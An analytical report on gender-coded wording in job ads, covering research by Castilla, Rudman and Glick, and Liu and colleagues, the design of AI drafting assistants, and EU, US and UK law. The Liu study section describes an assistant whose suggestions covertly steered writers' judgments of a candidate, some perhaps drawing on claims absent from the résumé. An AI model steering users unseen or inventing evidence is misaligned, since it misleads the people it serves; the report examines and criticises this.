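Castilla has argued, from application records and an experiment he analysed with Rho, that changing the language of job ads may not help organizations attract more women. This is a strong argument against spending much on rewording or treating it as a diversity policy. But it is not a reason to prefer masculine-coded wording, since switching to neutral wording does no harm if it has no effect on who applies.

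Because neutral wording has only a tiny benefit, it is harder to justify overriding employers or hiding the default from them. For the same reason, any note the assistant adds should describe the wording and make no claim about who will apply. An employer who reads "this ad is gender-neutral" may think nothing else needs changing and never reconsider conditions such as evening shifts, which probably matter more to applicants than the wording.

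The employer's intent should govern an ad's wording because the employer publishes the ad and answers for it. An assistant's developer in another country has no obvious right to choose its tone. A neutral default can respect the employer's intent because it applies only when the employer has expressed no preference. If an employer asks for a competitive person, the assistant should write *competitive*.

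The choice is harder when an employer pastes in last year's ad, full of gender-coded words, and asks for a similar one. The old ad is some evidence of what she wants, though it may only reflect a predecessor's choices. Rewriting it silently could override her preference. The assistant could keep the original wording and flag it, even if it writes neutrally when drafting from scratch.

If every employer used gender-fair job titles, applicants could not learn from them which employers are inclusive. This follows from the signalling account that Del Carpio and Fujiwara, and Gorny and colleagues, use to explain their results. A gender-fair title is informative only if inclusive employers are more likely to use it.

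If an assistant writes gender-inclusive job titles by default, employers with no interest in equality will publish them too, and inclusive employers will lose an easy way to stand out. These employers can still offer details that are harder to fake, such as the length of parental leave or the share of women on the team. This objection to neutral defaults applies better to titles than to coded words, because a reader can see that *Entwickler:in* differs from *Entwickler* but may not notice that an ad lacks the word *competitive*.

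Inclusive wording can misdescribe a workplace. Monideepa Tarafdar, who led the grant behind the study of 28.6 million UK ads, told UMass Amherst that people can recognise superficial language about diversity, equity and inclusion. She advises employers to avoid boilerplate and describe what they actually do. The researchers didn't ask applicants whether they found the wording insincere, and they suggest doubts about employers' sincerity only as a possible explanation for some of the results. Her advice is still sensible, because a false description wastes applicants' time even if they believe it.

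Removing a word such as *dominant* makes an advertisement more neutral without adding any claim about the employer. Inclusive wording such as "a supportive, family-friendly team" does add a claim, and because it may be untrue, a neutral default should leave it out unless the employer has supplied it.

A neutral ad can still mislead by omission. If a sales office ranks its staff every month, applicants should know that it is competitive. They would learn more from "Commission makes up half of your pay, and we publish monthly rankings" than from the word "competitive". Men and women who would hate these conditions can then look elsewhere.

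### Feminised job descriptions and assertive women

Adding feminine-coded requirements to an ad could hurt some of the women it is supposed to help. In *Feminized management and backlash toward agentic women*, Rudman and Glick (1999) asked participants to make hiring recommendations for a management job whose description required either agentic traits alone or both agentic and communal traits. Participants thought agentic women had weaker social skills than agentic men, but this perception reduced the women's chances only when the job also required communal traits.

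The same researchers repeated the experiment with 179 students (Rudman and Glick, 2001, *Prescriptive Gender Stereotypes and Backlash Toward Agentic Women*). The job was managing a university computer lab. The masculine description asked for someone technically skilled, ambitious, strongly independent and able to work well under pressure. The feminised one kept these requirements and added helpfulness, sensitivity to new users' needs and the ability to listen carefully.

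Students read an essay supposedly by the applicant and watched a video of a job interview. Male and female applicants used identical scripts. In the agentic version, the applicant's essay divided people into winners and losers and declared an ambition to be in charge. In the other version, the applicant was also confident about past achievements, but the essay was about helping people and feeling connected to them. The students then rated how likely the applicant was to get an interview and the job, from 1 to 5:

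| Applicant | Masculine description | Feminised description |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic man | 3.11 | 3.52 |
| Agentic woman | 3.35 | 2.84 |
| Agentic and communal man | 3.22 | 3.43 |
| Agentic and communal woman | 2.98 | 3.07 |

The agentic man scored 0.68 points higher than the agentic woman for the feminised job. She scored slightly higher than he did for the masculine job, but the difference was not significant. Adding communal traits to the job description lowered her rating by 0.51 points and raised his by 0.41, even though his essay was just as ruthless. Rudman and Glick attribute the gap to an expectation that women should be nice, which a job description can turn into a reason for rejecting a woman who isn't.

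The evidence is limited because each combination of applicant and description had only 16 to 27 student raters, and because the assertive applicant, who divided the world into winners and losers, was more domineering than most assertive women. The evidence is also weak for Rudman and Glick's conclusion that a woman can avoid the penalty by appearing both competent and kind. The woman who did so still scored 0.36 points below the equivalent man for the feminised job, and an experiment with groups of about 25 would detect a true gap of that size only about three times in ten.

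The finding matters for how a drafting assistant makes an ad neutral. The assistant can remove masculine-coded words, or it can balance them with feminine-coded ones, as the algorithm by Hu and colleagues does. Rudman and Glick's feminised description is close to a balanced ad, since it keeps the agentic requirements and adds communal ones. If the people who choose among applicants use the ad as a checklist, balancing could give them a new reason to reject assertive women, whereas removing *ambitious* would not.

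Some jobs require communal skills. A computer lab manager has to listen to confused users, for example, and an ad should mention this duty. The better safeguard in such cases is for the employer to ask every candidate for the same evidence of having helped people during the selection process.

### Influence on the person writing

An assistant's suggestions can also affect the person who accepts them. Liu and colleagues recruited 672 people in the United States to compare two invented candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. The researchers matched the two résumés on qualifications. Participants read the résumés, put them aside, and wrote about 150 words on each candidate. An assistant running GPT-4o suggested short phrases whenever they pressed a key. Participants had to view suggestions at least eight times but could ignore them.

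The suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, each participant was randomly assigned neutral phrases, communal ones such as "social, friendly and approachable", or agentic ones such as "confident in financial analysis". Participants accepted 73 percent of the suggestions about her, and the accepted phrases made up 39 percent of the words they wrote about her.

| Suggestions about Jennifer | Salary offered to Jennifer ($) | Salary offered to John ($) | Would hire Jennifer (%) | Would rather work with Jennifer (%) |
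|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 64,132 | 65,116 | 41.5 | 67 |
| Communal | 64,174 | 64,845 | 39.7 | 71 |
| Agentic | 64,446 | 64,802 | 44.6 | 57 |

With agentic suggestions, the salary gap shrank from $984 to $356 and was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions eliminated the gap, but the loss of significance doesn't prove that the gap differed from the one in the neutral group. Half of the narrowing came from lower offers to John, whose suggestions were the same in every group. The differences in hiring were small enough to be due to chance.

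The clearer effect on judgment was that participants who saw agentic suggestions rated Jennifer as less warm and were less keen to work with her. Liu and colleagues see this as a possible sign of the backlash that Rudman and Glick studied.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from writing the evaluations. Participants who accepted more suggestions didn't consistently judge Jennifer differently from those who accepted fewer. They could also reread their evaluations while rating her, so the slanted text itself may have influenced their ratings. To strengthen the agentic and communal suggestions, the researchers also gave the model a slightly altered version of the letter from Jennifer's internship supervisor. Some suggestions may therefore have reflected claims that weren't in the résumé participants had read, which in a real assistant would amount to inventing evidence about a candidate.

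Most participants didn't realise that the assistant was steering them. Liu and colleagues report that they were largely unaware of the purpose, although some guessed that the study was about gender. (One sentence in the paper suggests that this group did notice the steering, but a *not* seems to be missing.)

The experiment involved evaluations of candidates, not job ads. Ads could have a similar effect, because a manager who advertises for a *competitive* person may look for competitiveness in the interviews. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it does happen, typical wording would influence the manager as much as neutral wording would, so a builder can't avoid influencing employers by copying past ads.

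Liu and colleagues compare their method to a nudge, such as making a printer use both sides of the paper by default. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a person can easily see and change a printer setting, while someone who sees only agentic suggestions doesn't know what else the model might have offered. As one remedy, they propose showing neutral and agentic suggestions together. For hiring managers, they suggest an informed opt-in, in which the employer's staff know that the assistant may counter gender stereotypes and are able to turn this off. They also ask who should decide which patterns of language to counter.

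Disclosure creates a dilemma for Liu and colleagues, because their method changes the writer's own judgment and may work less well if she knows about it. Neutral wording in a job ad avoids this dilemma because it is meant to affect applicants, who read the same text whether or not the employer knows why the assistant chose it. Telling the employer has almost no downside unless she changes the wording back, and that is her decision to make. So announced neutral wording is the best of the four designs for an employer who has expressed no preference. Silent neutral wording gives applicants the same ad but hides the choice from the employer for no benefit.

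The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, stated that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Defaulting to neutral wording needn't break that rule, particularly if the company running the drafting tool chose the default. But a short note telling the employer about the default would remove most of the doubt about whether it does.

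### The law on job ads

The European Union is introducing a legal duty for employers to make job ads and job titles gender-neutral, under Article 5(3) of the Pay Transparency Directive. According to CMS's *Equal pay employers have a clear list of tasks ahead of them*, the directive applies to all public and private employers. The European Parliament (2023) approved it by 427 votes to 79, with 76 abstentions.

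The EU Pay Transparency Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 7 June 2026. In September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* counted only five of the 27 states that had fully adopted the rules: Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia. Spain followed on 19 November with a decree-law that explicitly requires gender-neutral job ads and job titles, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker*.

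Other countries have adopted parts of the directive without this rule. Deloitte reports that Estonia's new recruitment law has no rule on gender-neutral titles, and neither do the laws that Finland's parliament passed on 11 November. In Belgium, the French Community requires gender-neutral ads and titles only in its public sector. Germany has published no bill, and Sweden's government has said it doesn't intend to propose one.

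The European Commission confirmed on 22 May that it would not delay the directive, and the law firm King & Spalding sees legal action against late states as a realistic prospect. According to Mondaq's *Did Member States Meet The Deadline?*, workers generally can't sue an employer under the directive until their state passes its own law. Courts may still interpret existing national law in line with the directive.

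The directive doesn't list the words that make an ad gendered. A masculine title such as *ingeniero*, used alone, is an obvious risk in Spain, but it is much less clear that *competitive* breaks the rule. A drafting assistant for employers in these countries should therefore use gender-fair titles by default, whatever its builder decides about adjectives. The employer is responsible for complying and may not realise that an unedited draft breaks the rule.

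In the United States, Title VII bans job ads that indicate a preference based on sex, unless sex is a genuine requirement of the job. An ad for a "salesman" could violate this ban, but employers are largely free to use *competitive* and *supportive* because neither word indicates such a preference.

British law used to be more specific about job titles. The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 treated titles such as *waiter*, *salesgirl* and *postman* as evidence of an intention to discriminate unless the ad indicated otherwise. The Equality Act 2010, which replaced it, does not list titles. It bans discrimination in the arrangements employers make for filling jobs, including practices that look neutral but put one sex at a particular disadvantage. Someone who challenged an ad for its coded words would have to show that disadvantage, which would be difficult to do from the application records. The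 UK government has also sought comments on its own pay transparency proposal, according to National Law Review's *Pay Transparency Compliance Underway Across the EU* (2026).

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended for recruitment or selection as high-risk. Its examples are placing targeted job ads, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list doesn't include writing ads, but it isn't exhaustive, so a drafting tool sold to recruiters might still fall into the category. The act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. There is a good case that this exemption covers a tool that only writes drafts for a person to review, but no such case for a product that also ranks applicants.
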